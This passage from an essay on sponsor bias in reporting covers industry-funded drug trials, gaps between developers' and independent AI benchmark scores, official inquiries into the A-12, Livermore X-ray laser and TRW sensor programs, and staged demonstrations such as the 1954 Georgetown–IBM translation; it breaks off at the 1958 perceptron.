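Most reports of clinical trials name their funders, so researchers can fairly easily compare industry-funded trials with others to look for a patron's effect. In 2017, Lundh and colleagues' Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, examined 75 papers that compared sponsored and independent studies of drugs and medical devices. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

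| What the review compared | Risk ratio, industry-sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favor the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Conclusions favor the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favor the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
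| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies find that a product works, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies do. *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes* reports that an earlier version of the review, with 48 papers, put the ratio at 1.24, so the estimate looks stable.

The figure for harms is much less informative. It rests on four papers, and its interval runs from well below 1 to almost 3, so sponsored studies might report reassuring results on harms less often than independent ones, or far more often. The reviewers graded this evidence as very low in quality, compared with moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions. The review is therefore good evidence that sponsored studies are more favorable about benefits, but it provides little evidence on whether they understate risks.

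The reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how well they randomized patients, concealed the assignment or followed patients up. Sponsored studies more often had adequate blinding (keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment). The reviewers also found no difference in selective outcome reporting, as measured by standard checks. This is some evidence against the simplest suspicion, that companies run a trial and then drop the outcomes they don't like.

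Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) reports other ways to get a favorable result that the reviewers listed, including how sponsors frame the question and design the study, and "spin" in the conclusions. For example, a company might compare its painkiller with too low a dose of a rival's in an otherwise flawless trial, and a reader who checks only the quality of the trial will not notice. Spin fits the finding that the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their results less often than those of other studies. A doctor or official who reads only the conclusions is reading the most favorable part of the paper.

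But companies choose which trials to fund rather than being assigned them at random, and they prefer drugs that have done well in earlier tests. Their trials would therefore succeed more often even if everyone reported everything. Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called it "definitive evidence" that industry funding biases results. That seems too strong for a comparison of this kind, though choosing promising drugs less easily explains the mismatch between results and conclusions.

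The amount of industry involvement also seems to matter. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with at least some industry funding and found that results favored the sponsor in 92% of those funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. The share was 93% when only industry analysts handled the data and 87% otherwise, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures are probably higher than for trials in general, because doctors are more likely to cite a trial of a drug that works.

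Results in other fields are less uniform. Among 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juices, the odds of a favorable result were four to eight times as high when the drink's manufacturer had funded the work. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, notes that none of the 16 intervention studies with only industry funding reported an unfavorable result, compared with 7 of the other 19. In surgery, however, five studies found an association between sponsorship and positive results and six did not, according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. The only two of the eleven that had searched for trials systematically found no association.

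The medical comparisons and the disclosure game have opposite weaknesses, since the game had small stakes and the medical comparisons leave the cause uncertain. In both, reports lean toward what benefits the person reporting, and this can happen without anyone making a false statement. They can't be used to estimate how much a weapons contractor shades its reports, because a contractor's progress briefing has neither the game's simple rules nor a trial's published protocol.

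### Industry money and benchmark scores in AI research

Industry money is common in AI research. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found a conflict of interest in a third of peer-reviewed papers on natural language processing. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch, 2025) found that the industry-funded share of AI papers rose from less than 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020, and that these papers mostly cite one another. Neither study measured whether industry-funded papers report more favorable results, the comparison Cochrane made for drugs.

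Benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks for AI models, allow a more direct check because others can run the same test behind a developer's published score. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a project by Sam Donahue at a research fellowship program, compared 194 pairs of scores on 15 benchmarks. Developers' own scores were on average 5.0 percentage points higher than independent ones (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6), though this gap may not reflect inflation. In *About This Project*, Donahue (2026) reports no significant difference in this gap between American and Chinese companies.

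The research group Epoch AI found more reassuring results when it compared eight developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with scores from its own runs. It used one model per developer, from 2023 to 2025. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

Epoch's test provides stronger evidence about the eight models together than about any one of them. Its margin of error on a single model is large enough to hide an inflation of three or four points. Six of the eight developers reported higher scores than Epoch measured, but the average difference was only about 0.7 points. If the errors are independent, averaging over eight models reduces the standard error to about one point, so an average inflation of five points on this benchmark is very unlikely.

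Both findings could still be true. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test that is easy to rerun, and developers may have more room to make favorable choices on other benchmarks. But the five-point figure calls for some caution. SPAR's methodology page, *How We Built This*, describes a gap of 0.2 points as "typical" of the average, which does not fit an average of 5.0. SPAR also relied on an AI model to decide which scores were comparable, and an audit of the project found 27 methodological issues, including arbitrary rules for outliers.

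Two honest evaluators can also get different scores. In 2024 Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs and attributed the gap to different settings. Even for a simple multiple-choice test, Epoch AI found that several implementations differed in how they worded the question and in temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. A developer may tune these settings for its own model only to show what the model can do, but the comparison will favor that model if the developer doesn't do the same for its competitors' models.

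Luck also affects reported scores. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes 23 runs of one unchanged setup on LiveMCPBench, a benchmark of 95 tasks that models perform with software tools. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4%, partly because the AI model that graded the answers also rewrote its grading criteria each time. A developer with these results could publish only the best run and truthfully report a score 7.4 points above the mean, so a reader, like Milgrom's buyer, would need to know the number of runs.

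Readers seldom have a second score to compare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 50,000 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% of which had a score from only one party. In 94 of 181 groups of results from more than one organization, scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. That threshold does not account for chance variation, and a gap does not by itself mean that the developer had the higher score. Independent results were more common for safety benchmarks than for agentic ones, which test whether a model can carry out tasks on its own.

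Comparisons with rival models have similar problems. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a November review of 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights, found that developers reran the rival models under the same setup as their own in only eight. Twenty-two reports copied at least some of the rivals' scores from other reports. Developers can't always run a competitor's model, but copied scores leave readers unsure whether a difference comes from the models or from the tests. Eight of the 40 reports included at least one third-party evaluation.

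Better records would help separate these explanations. For 180 combinations that both a developer and an outside evaluator had reported, Reuel and colleagues checked for basic settings needed to rerun the test, such as temperature and maximum answer length. The outside evaluators had supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. Without them, a reader who finds a five-point gap can't tell whether the developer chose a flattering setup, had a lucky run or tested the model differently.

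## Inquiry records from weapons programs

Outsiders who suspect that a developer's results are flattering can rarely look at its files. In weapons programs, a public failure or an accusation of fraud has sometimes given investigators access. The fullest record concerns the Navy's A-12, a stealthy carrier-based attack aircraft meant to replace the aging A-6. The records on an X-ray laser and a missile-defense sensor are more ambiguous, and show how hard it can be to decide afterwards whether anyone misled a patron.

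### Why the A-12's builders had reason to be optimistic

In January 1988 the Navy gave General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas a contract to develop the A-12 and build eight test aircraft, with a first flight in June 1990. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991), the target price was $4.38 billion and the ceiling was $4.78 billion. The companies would have to pay any cost above the ceiling.

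The companies could bill the Navy every month for 80% of their allowable costs. If the estimated final cost rose above the ceiling, a formula called the loss ratio reduced each of these progress payments so that the government would not fund the overrun. When officials finally applied the formula in September 1990, with an estimate of $5.35 billion, it cut the payments by almost 10%. Under the same formula, an overrun of $1 billion would have cut them by about 17%. The companies would therefore start losing cash as soon as they admitted that an overrun was coming, long before they had spent the extra money.

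Chester Paul Beach, the senior Navy lawyer who led the Navy's 1990 inquiry, found that managers at both companies were under pressure from above to bring in cash. *How the A-12 Went Down* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1991) quotes his view that this pressure "would create an incentive to be optimistic." Government auditors later found that McDonnell Douglas had prepared two higher estimates in April and May 1990, both showing a loss, and had used neither in its payment requests. They calculated that the Navy had overpaid the companies by $227 million. The auditors referred this to criminal investigators as a potential irregularity, but the referral does not prove that anyone meant to cheat. The Navy got the money back by withholding and reducing later payments.

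Shareholders depended on the same forecast. General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas had agreed to split profits and losses on the A-12 equally, but for the same quarter of 1990 General Dynamics reported a $450 million loss and McDonnell Douglas reported none. Both followed the usual accounting rules. McDonnell Douglas was counting on future cost cuts and on claims it had not yet filed against the government, and the Inspector General's auditors thought it should have reported a loss.

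### How the lowest estimate became the official one

Debbie D'Angelo, a cost analyst for the Navy's program manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, worked from the companies' monthly cost reports. In a teaching case based partly on the Beach report, David Christensen and Robin Boneck describe what happened to her figures. IMA, an association of management accountants, published the case in 2013.

Following her office's practice, D'Angelo gave a single estimate in her written reports, the lowest she could support. It assumed that the remaining work would go as well as the work so far had on average, which is too optimistic when a program is getting worse. Suppose a program has $4 billion of planned work, and the first $1 billion of it costs $1 billion but the second costs $1.4 billion. At the average rate so far, the whole program will cost $4.8 billion. At the latest rate, it will cost $5.2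 billion. D'Angelo's supervisor told investigators that the office reported the lower type of estimate to give the program manager "maximum flexibility in representing his program." The office could do this without falsifying anything because it had already chosen the calculation that gave the lowest number.

D'Angelo also gave Elberfeld higher estimates, which she thought were more accurate. In early 1989 she told him to expect a final cost of $4.575 billion, or around $5 billion at worst. His next quarterly report to the Pentagon put it at $4.12 billion. In July she warned in a footnote to her formal summary that a different index would put the cost about $200 million above the ceiling. In November 1989 and February 1990, Elberfeld replaced her estimate with a lower one because he believed that the companies' performance would improve. Beach called his projections "unreasonably optimistic"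 and unsupported by the facts he had. That is a criticism of his judgment, and he may well have been sincere.

The program's milestones were not much of a check either. *Naval Aviation* (GAO, 1992) reports that the Navy accepted a major design review in December 1989 although the contractors' work was incomplete. Beach found that the companies, with the Navy's approval, had made it look as if they were passing milestones by moving unfinished work to later stages.

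### From a briefing to silence

In December 1989, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered a review of four aircraft programs, including the A-12. D'Angelo had instructions to give the reviewers only the official figures. When one of them, Jo Ann Vines, asked whether there were other estimates, D'Angelo said yes but didn't offer to show them, and Vines didn't ask to see them.

On March 26, 1990, the Pentagon's cost management office first got access to the A-12's cost reports. Its head, Gary Christle, compared them with those of earlier aircraft programs at the same stage. Within a day or two he reported that the contract would exceed its ceiling by at least $1 billion. The Inspector General wrote that Christle had also predicted a delay of at least a year, but the Pentagon's research director objected that the analysis had not covered the schedule.

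Christle's warning reached Cheney in a weak form. Christle's superior, John Christie, told Cheney at a briefing on March 28 that costs could go a few hundred million dollars over, and raised this to $1 billion on April 5. John Betti, the under secretary in charge of acquisition, heard the estimate from Christle's side on April 4 but did not treat it as urgent. He later called Christle very knowledgeable but a "new kid on the block" about the A-12. Elberfeld's briefing on April 14 described the program as on track and left out the $1 billion estimate. Three days later Betti wrote to Cheney that only the A-12 carried a cost or schedule risk. He reported the companies' views and omitted his own staff's estimate. On April 26 Cheney assured Congress that the program appeared to be "reasonably well-handled at this point."

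Elberfeld said the companies first admitted to him on May 4 that they would very likely exceed the ceiling. The Beach report also records that he told two superiors on May 10 that the companies had admitted to being at or over it on April 25, the day before Cheney testified.

Elberfeld now recommended a candid briefing for Gerald Cann, the Navy's acquisition chief. Elberfeld's superior, Rear Admiral John Calvert, did not want to bring Cann a problem without a solution, because Cann might then impose one that Calvert disliked. Calvert told Elberfeld to reduce the briefing to a two-page paper, which soon became one page. Then he told Elberfeld not to bring even that to a meeting with Cann about buying the first six production aircraft. Elberfeld went to the meeting and kept quiet, later explaining that speaking up would have been contrary to Calvert's wishes.

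The Navy ordered the six aircraft on May 31 for about $1.2 billion. The next day the companies announced that they would miss the schedule, fail to meet some specifications and exceed the ceiling by more than they could absorb. By December the A-12 program office estimated the contractors' cost at $7.5 billion, so even Christle's alarming figure had been much too low. Cheney refused to rescue the program, and the Navy canceled it on January 7, 1991.

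According to GAO's *Navy A-12* (1990), the Pentagon's June status report on the A-12 program did not reach Congress until October 29, one day after members had adjourned and several days after they had passed the defense budget.

### Who was to blame

Beach's team spent three months on the inquiry, interviewed 60 people and collected about 9,000 documents. Beach concluded that the existing controls would have revealed the trouble if people had used them properly. *A-12 Avenger II*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, states more bluntly that the managers lacked objectivity and disregarded the analysts. Beach faulted Elberfeld's judgment, Calvert's failure to inform Cann, and poor oversight by the admiral who headed the Naval Air Systems Command.

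But Beach also backed Elberfeld's claim that he had "repeatedly and forcefully" told his superiors about major challenges in the program. This is hard to reconcile with the cheerful briefings, though both could be true. A manager may complain to his bosses about difficulties and then help them give their own bosses a more favorable account.

The Department of Defense Inspector General found no evidence that anyone in the defense secretary's office had deliberately suppressed Christle's estimate. She thought it unrealistic to expect officials to have checked his work by April 5. But they had three more weeks before Cheney testified, and Betti spent them collecting general assurances. He never insisted that the Navy or the companies find an error in the analysis. He had also seen an earlier warning. The previous autumn, the comptroller's staff had projected a $500 million overrun in a draft,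 which the comptroller withdrew after Betti and Navy Secretary Lawrence Garrett disagreed with it. Betti resigned in December 1990.

Wayne Abba defends Betti, although he worked for Christle and might have been expected to resent Betti. *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (Abba, 2026) is adapted from a term paper that Abba submitted in January 1991, days before the cancellation. He and Christle considered Betti the most effective person to have held the job. According to Abba, Betti had asked managers to tell him about any "storm clouds on the horizon," and when he heard the estimate, he first wanted to telephone the heads of both companies. Christle and two other officials advised him to wait because of sensitive contract negotiations.

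According to Abba, when Betti did call, on April 13, General Dynamics told him that the cost might exceed the ceiling by $100 million to $300 million, which the company could absorb. According to the Inspector General's summary of the Beach report, however, the chief executive told Betti that he still expected to stay within the ceiling, and only later told investigators that he had thought an overrun of that size possible. If so, the chief executive gave Betti a stronger assurance than he himself believed, which helps Betti's defense more than Abba's version does.

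Abba adds that Beach's team judged Betti's actions appropriate. Betti had named three people from his own organization to that team, including Christle. GAO interpreted the same inquiry as finding both the Navy and the defense secretary's office negligent.

Others thought all these judgments were too mild. The Christian Science Monitor's *The A-12*, a May 1991 opinion piece, argued that Betti, his deputy, Garrett and Cann had all known of the problem and done nothing. In a Senate speech, *Nomination of Navy Capt. Jeffrey A. Cook*, Grassley (1996) quoted a 1994 report by the Pentagon's criminal investigators, who found that Garrett and other Navy officials had "withheld, concealed, and/or suppressed" adverse information. Beach had concluded that Garrett and Cann neither knew of large further cost increases nor had reason to expect them. This is debatable even for Cann, because Christle had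 presented his $1 billion projection at an April 18 meeting with him, as an example of a method of analysis. The authorities decided not to prosecute Garrett or court-martial Elberfeld, so no court tested the accusations.

The companies denied that they had defaulted and blamed the Navy for a flawed acquisition strategy and for withholding knowledge they needed. A judge at first ruled in their favor, then reversed himself in 2001, and the two sides did not settle until 2014.

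The analysts were right, and Christle received a medal. But D'Angelo and Tom Hafer, the budget analyst behind the comptroller's $500 million projection, got lower performance ratings, according to congressional investigators whom IMA cites.

### The X-ray laser at Livermore

The dispute over the X-ray laser was about how to describe an unproven idea, whereas the A-12's cost reports contained numbers that anyone with access could check. In the early 1980s, scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which the University of California ran for the Department of Energy, hoped to use a nuclear explosion to power X-ray beams that could destroy missiles in flight. The physicist Edward Teller promoted the idea in letters to senior officials. Roy Woodruff, the associate director in charge of the work, thought the letters "overly optimistic and technically incorrect." GAO's *Strategic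 Defense Initiative Program* (1988) traces what each of them wrote.

On December 22, 1983, Teller told George Keyworth, the President's science adviser, that three measurements from a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions, and that the laser was ready for engineering. Woodruff drafted a correction within a week. He wanted to say "solid qualitative agreement," which implied a weaker understanding of the physics, and to add that many basic questions had to be answered before engineering could start. Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, preferred that he not send it, and he didn't. Batzel told GAO that Keyworth was a physicist who had already heard briefings on the laser and knew Teller to be a "technical optimist."

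A year later Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, about a more powerful version called Super-Excalibur. He told Nitze that a single laser the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force if the missiles came into its field of view. Super-Excalibur was still mainly theoretical, and nobody had tried it in a nuclear test. Woodruff drafted another correction, calling such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely." Batzel again preferred that he not send it. He pointed out that Teller's letters contained many qualifiers and contradicted no laws of physics, and objected that Woodruff's draft discussed funding, which was supposed to go through the Department of Energy.

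Batzel's first argument resembles the cheap-talk models, in which a patron who knows that a speaker exaggerates can discount the claim. Keyworth may have been able to do this. The argument is weaker for an arms negotiator, who might not have known how much to discount a famous physicist's claims.

Batzel only partly silenced Woodruff. Woodruff met Keyworth in February 1984 and discussed Teller's letter with Nitze for part of a two-hour meeting in February 1985, but he left nothing in writing. He never raised the laser with McFarlane. Teller's colleague Lowell Wood briefed William Casey, the director of central intelligence, on the laser, but Woodruff could not get a meeting with Casey afterward. Woodruff resigned from his post in October 1985 and later filed a grievance alleging that Batzel had retaliated against him.

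GAO's report damaged Woodruff's case most by comparing his statements with Teller's. Three weeks after Teller's letter to Keyworth, Woodruff had sent Keyworth and other officials a memorandum describing two of the same three measurements as "in excellent quantitative agreement with predictions." He used the word "qualitative" only for the third, and added that nobody could yet judge whether a weapon was feasible. After Teller's letters of December 1984, Woodruff and other managers also began to mention Super-Excalibur's brightness goal in their presentations. Woodruff wrote in a draft he circulated inside the laboratory that it was "much too early to sell this as anything more than a concept," but that version did not go to the Department of Energy.

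GAO also found that Livermore's scientists disagreed about whether Teller's statements were accurate. Most of those who gave an opinion thought reaching Super-Excalibur's goal within a few years was conceivable, or at least not impossible. The terms were also vague, since GAO found no agreed number at which "qualitative" agreement became "quantitative."

GAO compared Teller's statements with the laboratory's official ones without checking whether the official ones were correct, so the two would match if managers had exaggerated as much as Teller did. The managers depended on the same patron, and their forecasts assumed budgets that never arrived. GAO did not look for an official statement matching the boldest claim, the desk-sized laser, and in 1986 Batzel himself told Congress that no data supported it. The comparison therefore makes it harder to see Woodruff as the only honest man at Livermore,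 but it doesn't show that Teller was right.

Two earlier reviewers, George Dacey and John Foster, had been more reassuring. They found that Teller and Wood were optimistic but had spoken as individuals, and the officials Foster consulted did not feel misled. But officials who supported an expensive program have reasons not to say they were fooled. Both reviewers were also close to the subject. Dacey had been president of another nuclear weapons laboratory, and Foster had been director of Livermore.

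### The 1997 sensor test and Nira Schwartz

In June 1997, a sensor built by Boeing flew into space to observe a mock warhead and eight decoys. The contractor TRW then ran the data through software meant to tell the warhead from the decoys, and reported that the software had succeeded.

In February 1996, Nira Schwartz, an engineer at TRW, told the company that a planned addition to the software, a mathematical filter for extracting the features of an object's infrared signal, did not work, and demanded that TRW inform its customers. TRW fired her the next month. She sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and share any money recovered, and later added an allegation that TRW had misrepresented the 1997 test. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002) examined what the contractors had told the Pentagon about the test, and a companion report with the same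 title and year covered Schwartz's allegations.

| Date of document | What the contractors put in writing |
|---|---|
| August 13, 1997 | The sensor detected the targets, and the software picked out the mock warhead |
| August 22, 1997 | The sensor's performance was "excellent," but it did not cool properly, its power supply was noisy, and it often detected objects that were not there |
| December 11, 1997 | The sensor was less likely to detect targets than expected, its calibration in flight was inconsistent, and the software raised the rank of another object near the end |
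| April 1, 1998 | The software's success rested on about a third of the target signals, and a module for replacing missing signals had not worked as designed |

GAO concluded that the contractors had disclosed the key results and limits, and that their reports together gave the responsible officials enough information to understand both. But the first report described the success and none of the problems. The contractors took more than seven months to put in writing that the main result rested on a third of the signals. They did so in a revised addendum, after questions from the project office, its technical adviser and criminal investigators.

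Boeing's officials said they had called the sensor excellent because they knew of no other that could have produced useful data at such high temperatures. TRW's engineers said they had analyzed only part of the data because the software they had ready could not process all of it and the sensor's temperature had fluctuated early in the flight. They added that a later run on more of the data had also picked out the warhead. Boeing said the last few seconds of data were blurred. GAO could not confirm that TRW had analyzed every usable signal. In some of the extra seconds that TRW added in 1998, a decoy began to rise in the ranking, though the warhead stayed on top. GAO couldn't tell whether the remaining seconds would have changed the result.

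Officials in the project office said that the contractors had told them in late August 1997 about every problem. Neither side could produce a record of those conversations. The office did not tell others in the Pentagon about the problems, because it was responsible for the contract and considered them normal for an early test and easy to fix. That may have been a reasonable technical judgment, but it left one office to decide what the rest of the department needed to know.

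The evidence on Schwartz's original complaint is mixed. In November 1996, engineers at Nichols Research, the project office's technical adviser, found that the filter could extract features only if it had a lot of advance information about the signal. In 1998 they repeated the work with a design closer to TRW's, and that design performed well against simple threats. TRW had already removed the filter in October 1996, saying it needed more computing power than the vehicle had.

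Two reviews of the main software were favorable but limited. Nichols tested it on simulated targets, with perfect advance knowledge of what they would look like. A team of scientists from federally funded research centers used flight data that TRW and Boeing had already processed, and got essentially the same results as TRW. GAO wrote that neither review had proved or disproved TRW's claim. The Justice Department drew on both reviews when it decided in March 1999 not to join Schwartz's lawsuit. The Army had also advised that the contractors' bills were not false claims, noting that a research contract of this kind required only their "best efforts." An overstated result may therefore mislead a patron without giving it grounds to recover any money.

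### Secrecy as a barrier to internal review

Secrecy did the most harm in the A-12 program. Christle's office routinely reviewed large contracts, but it had no access to the A-12 until March 1990 because the A-12 was a "special access" program, with controls beyond ordinary classification. Christle then worked quickly, which suggests that secrecy had delayed a warning that was otherwise easy to produce, though an earlier warning would still have had to get past Betti and Calvert.

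Hafer, the budget analyst, had clearance, but when he sent the A-12 office about six pages of questions in 1989, staff would let him read the answers only on the premises, without taking notes. D'Angelo was in the room but had orders not to discuss the figures. She gave a slight nod when Hafer worked out the overrun for himself.

Security rules also gave the contractor control over the reviewers' work. In January 1990, a team of Pentagon cost analysts visited General Dynamics and had to hand over their notes for a security check. One set disappeared, and the company then decided it had contained nothing classified. The Inspector General found no breach of the rules but questioned any procedure that put overseers' notes in a contractor's hands. The following month, according to Grassley's account of the criminal investigation, officials cited a security violation and confiscated a Pentagon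 analyst's report that predicted a one-year delay. Investigators found it in the A-12 office's files with a note that read in part, "Keep this package quiet and close controlled."

Secrecy mattered less at Livermore, because Woodruff and the officials Teller had written to all had access to the classified information. Woodruff's letters went unsent because Batzel had the authority to block them. Classification mostly weakened the later public check. GAO's published report replaces dates and quantities with phrases such as "in the foreseeable future," so readers can't compare Teller's forecasts with what happened.

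In the TRW case, Boeing was competing with another company, so the project office protected commercial confidentiality by limiting contact between Nichols and the contractors' engineers. Nichols had to reconstruct the disputed filter from scattered documents in 1996 and got part of the design wrong, which may have made TRW's product look worse than it was. Secrecy, which can protect a dishonest team, can therefore also hurt an honest one. Military secrecy also had a purpose, because an enemy who knew what the sensor looked for could design better decoys. But GAO's auditors, who worked for Congress, waited almost four months for key documents.

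### What testimony shows and what hindsight distorts

In all three cases, the person or office that kept the news from going further had an ordinary administrative reason. Calvert wanted a solution before he reported the problem, Batzel wanted budget matters to go through the Department of Energy, and the sensor project office considered the contract its own business. Such reasons are so common that a reader of the files can't easily tell whether they were sincere, and a rule against lying would have changed little.

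According to Abba, Beach's team took its testimony under oath. Investigators with that power can check testimony against dated documents and other testimony, and they can question people who would never write a memoir. This is how the Beach report came to include Elberfeld's two dates for the companies' admission, and the difference between what the head of General Dynamics told Betti and what he had thought possible. Memoirists don't face such questioning, and Abba's account shows his loyalty to Christle and Betti on almost every page. But it also explains why Betti waited to call the companies, which the Inspector General's letter does not mention.

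An investigation that takes sworn testimony may still be incomplete or lack independence. Beach was a Navy lawyer investigating the Navy, and the later criminal investigators suspected Garrett and Elberfeld of withholding documents from an official inquiry. Inquiries also depend heavily on written records. Officials often passed on information about the A-12 by word of mouth, GAO did not try to establish what anyone at Livermore had said aloud, and the claim that TRW's customers knew everything in August 1997 rests on unrecorded meetings. A team can therefore hide information by talking instead of writing, and may also be unable to prove that it disclosed a fault in conversation.

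Hindsight makes the decisions look easier than they were. After the companies admitted the overrun, Christle's estimate looked like the one everybody should have believed. In April 1990 it was one of several estimates, it came from an analyst who had seen the data for only days, and it contradicted both the Navy and the contractors.

Part of the criticism of Betti still holds despite this objection. Analysts had tested Christle's kind of calculation on more than 400 programs since 1977, so its record was available at the time. It would have taken Betti little effort to ask the Navy to find a mistake in Christle's calculation, and the request would have been sensible even if Christle had turned out to be wrong.

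The risk of hindsight is greater with Teller's letters. Most of the scientists who gave GAO an opinion would not rule out the brightness that the desk-sized laser required, though the idea is easy to laugh at now. It is fairer to criticize Teller for describing a calculation to Nitze in terms that suited a weapon, a criticism that would hold even if the laser had eventually worked.

The TRW case has no outcome to judge in hindsight. Boeing chose a competitor's vehicle for the interceptor in 1998, so TRW's software never had to pick out a warhead in an intercept test.

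## Demonstrations staged for funders, buyers and the public

A patron who doesn't trust written reports can ask to see the system work. A demonstration is harder to fake than a forecast, because a missile either hits its target or misses. But the patron sees only one performance, usually under conditions the team chose.

A team staging a demonstration can pick inputs that its system handles well, or build the system to handle the chosen inputs. It can rehearse a self-driving car's route until the car stops making mistakes on it. Someone out of sight may be doing part of the work, and an editor can cut the pauses and failures from a film. Even an honest demonstration leaves out conditions that nobody tried, such as heavy rain. None of this requires a false statement, so a staged demonstration is often a form of selective disclosure.

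Failed attempts are especially easy to hide in a film. If a robot can fold a shirt only one time in five, a team that films ten attempts has an 89% chance of recording at least one success. A success rate also depends on which failures are counted. The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency once gave Congress a success rate for only the "endgame", the last phase of an intercept. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *An Assessment of the MDA's 'Endgame Success' Argument*, by critics of the program, also counts the tests that failed before that phase, which lowers the rate to 41% for the systems that intercept warheads in midcourse.

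### The Georgetown–IBM translation program, 1954

On January 7, 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into an IBM 701 computer, which printed English translations. One read, "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." Scientists, government specialists and reporters watched, and the New York Times reported it on the front page the next day. The program was a joint project of IBM and Georgetown University, where Leon Dostert, once Eisenhower's personal interpreter, ran the language institute.

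The audience heard about some of the program's limits. *The Georgetown-IBM demonstration, 7th January 1954* (Hutchins, 1994) reprints newspaper accounts that mention its vocabulary of only 250 words and its six grammar rules. Dostert said that the computer could not yet translate a whole book, and called the program "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation," after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights. But he also forecast that computers might be translating important kinds of text in several languages within five years, perhaps three. Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported his estimate that translating scientific and technical literature in general might take as many as 100 rules.

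Reporters could not see how closely the dictionary fitted the sentences. In 1967 Paul Garvin, the Georgetown linguist who had worked out the rules, published 49 of the sentences with their dictionary entries. Hutchins used them in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* to reconstruct how the program chose its words. The Russian verb *yavlyayetsya*, for example, can mean "appears" or "constitutes." The program chose between them by checking a code attached to the preceding word. "Vladimir" had the code for "appears," so the computer correctly printed "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning." The word for "understanding" had the code for "constitutes," which was right for a sentence about international understanding as a factor in politics. But the program would still have chosen "appears" in a sentence saying that Vladimir constituted an important factor.

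The team also avoided much of what makes Russian hard to translate. The sentences contained no questions, negatives or subordinate clauses, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Russian has no word for "the," so a translator has to decide where English needs it. The team mostly avoided this problem by choosing sentences whose English translations rarely needed it.

Most of the sentences, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes," were about chemistry and followed a few patterns. With a larger dictionary, the program could have translated many more like these. It could not have translated more sentences like the general ones, because the team had written codes specifically for those. IBM highlighted three of the general sentences in its press release, and newspapers preferred to quote them, so the public judged the program largely by its least representative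 results.

The demonstration would have been far more informative if the sentences had been chosen at random. If a system correctly translates 60 randomly chosen Russian sentences in a row, an observer can be 95% confident that it would correctly translate at least 95% of such sentences. When the sentences are chosen together with the dictionary, the observer learns almost nothing about how the system would handle any other sentence.

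Members of the Georgetown group denied faking anything, since the program did run and produced the translations by following its rules. Hutchins thinks this defense basically holds for the chemistry sentences but not for the others. Dostert's comparison with Kitty Hawk is also weaker than it sounds, because the Wrights went on improving their airplane, whereas the Georgetown researchers examined the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

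By then the Central Intelligence Agency, whose director was a good friend of Dostert's, was paying for further research at Georgetown through the National Science Foundation. It gave about $400,000 over three years and nearly $1.5 million later. Hutchins writes that attracting funds was probably a much more important aim for Dostert than anything he claimed for the program, and that government agencies accepted the optimistic predictions far too uncritically. Even as professional patrons, they apparently did not discount the demonstration enough.

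The demonstration had helped the field win funding, but it later hurt the field. After ten years of disappointing results, the funders set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). It concluded in 1966 that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation," and large-scale American funding virtually ended. The committee pointed out that the 1954 sentences had needed no correction while text from Georgetown's newer systems did, implying that the work had gone backward. It did not consider that the team had designed the 1954 program for a small range of sentences. ALPAC may have been right about the newer systems, but it compared them with a standard that no general translation program had met.

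An audience can guard against a staged translation demonstration by bringing its own text. At a 1961 conference in Teddington, England, a group led by a former Georgetown researcher showed excellent translations from the newspaper Pravda but refused to try the system on any other Russian text. Hutchins concludes that the group, which Georgetown had not authorized, clearly deceived its audience.

### The Navy's perceptron, 1958

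In July 1958 the Office of Naval Research announced in Washington that it was funding the perceptron, a machine that could learn from examples and was loosely modeled on nerve cells. Its inventor, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, had not built one yet, so he simulated one on the Weather Bureau's IBM 704 computer. In one experiment the simulated perceptron received 100 images of a square, placed at random on the left or right, and identified the correct side 97 times. The New York Times wrote that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence."

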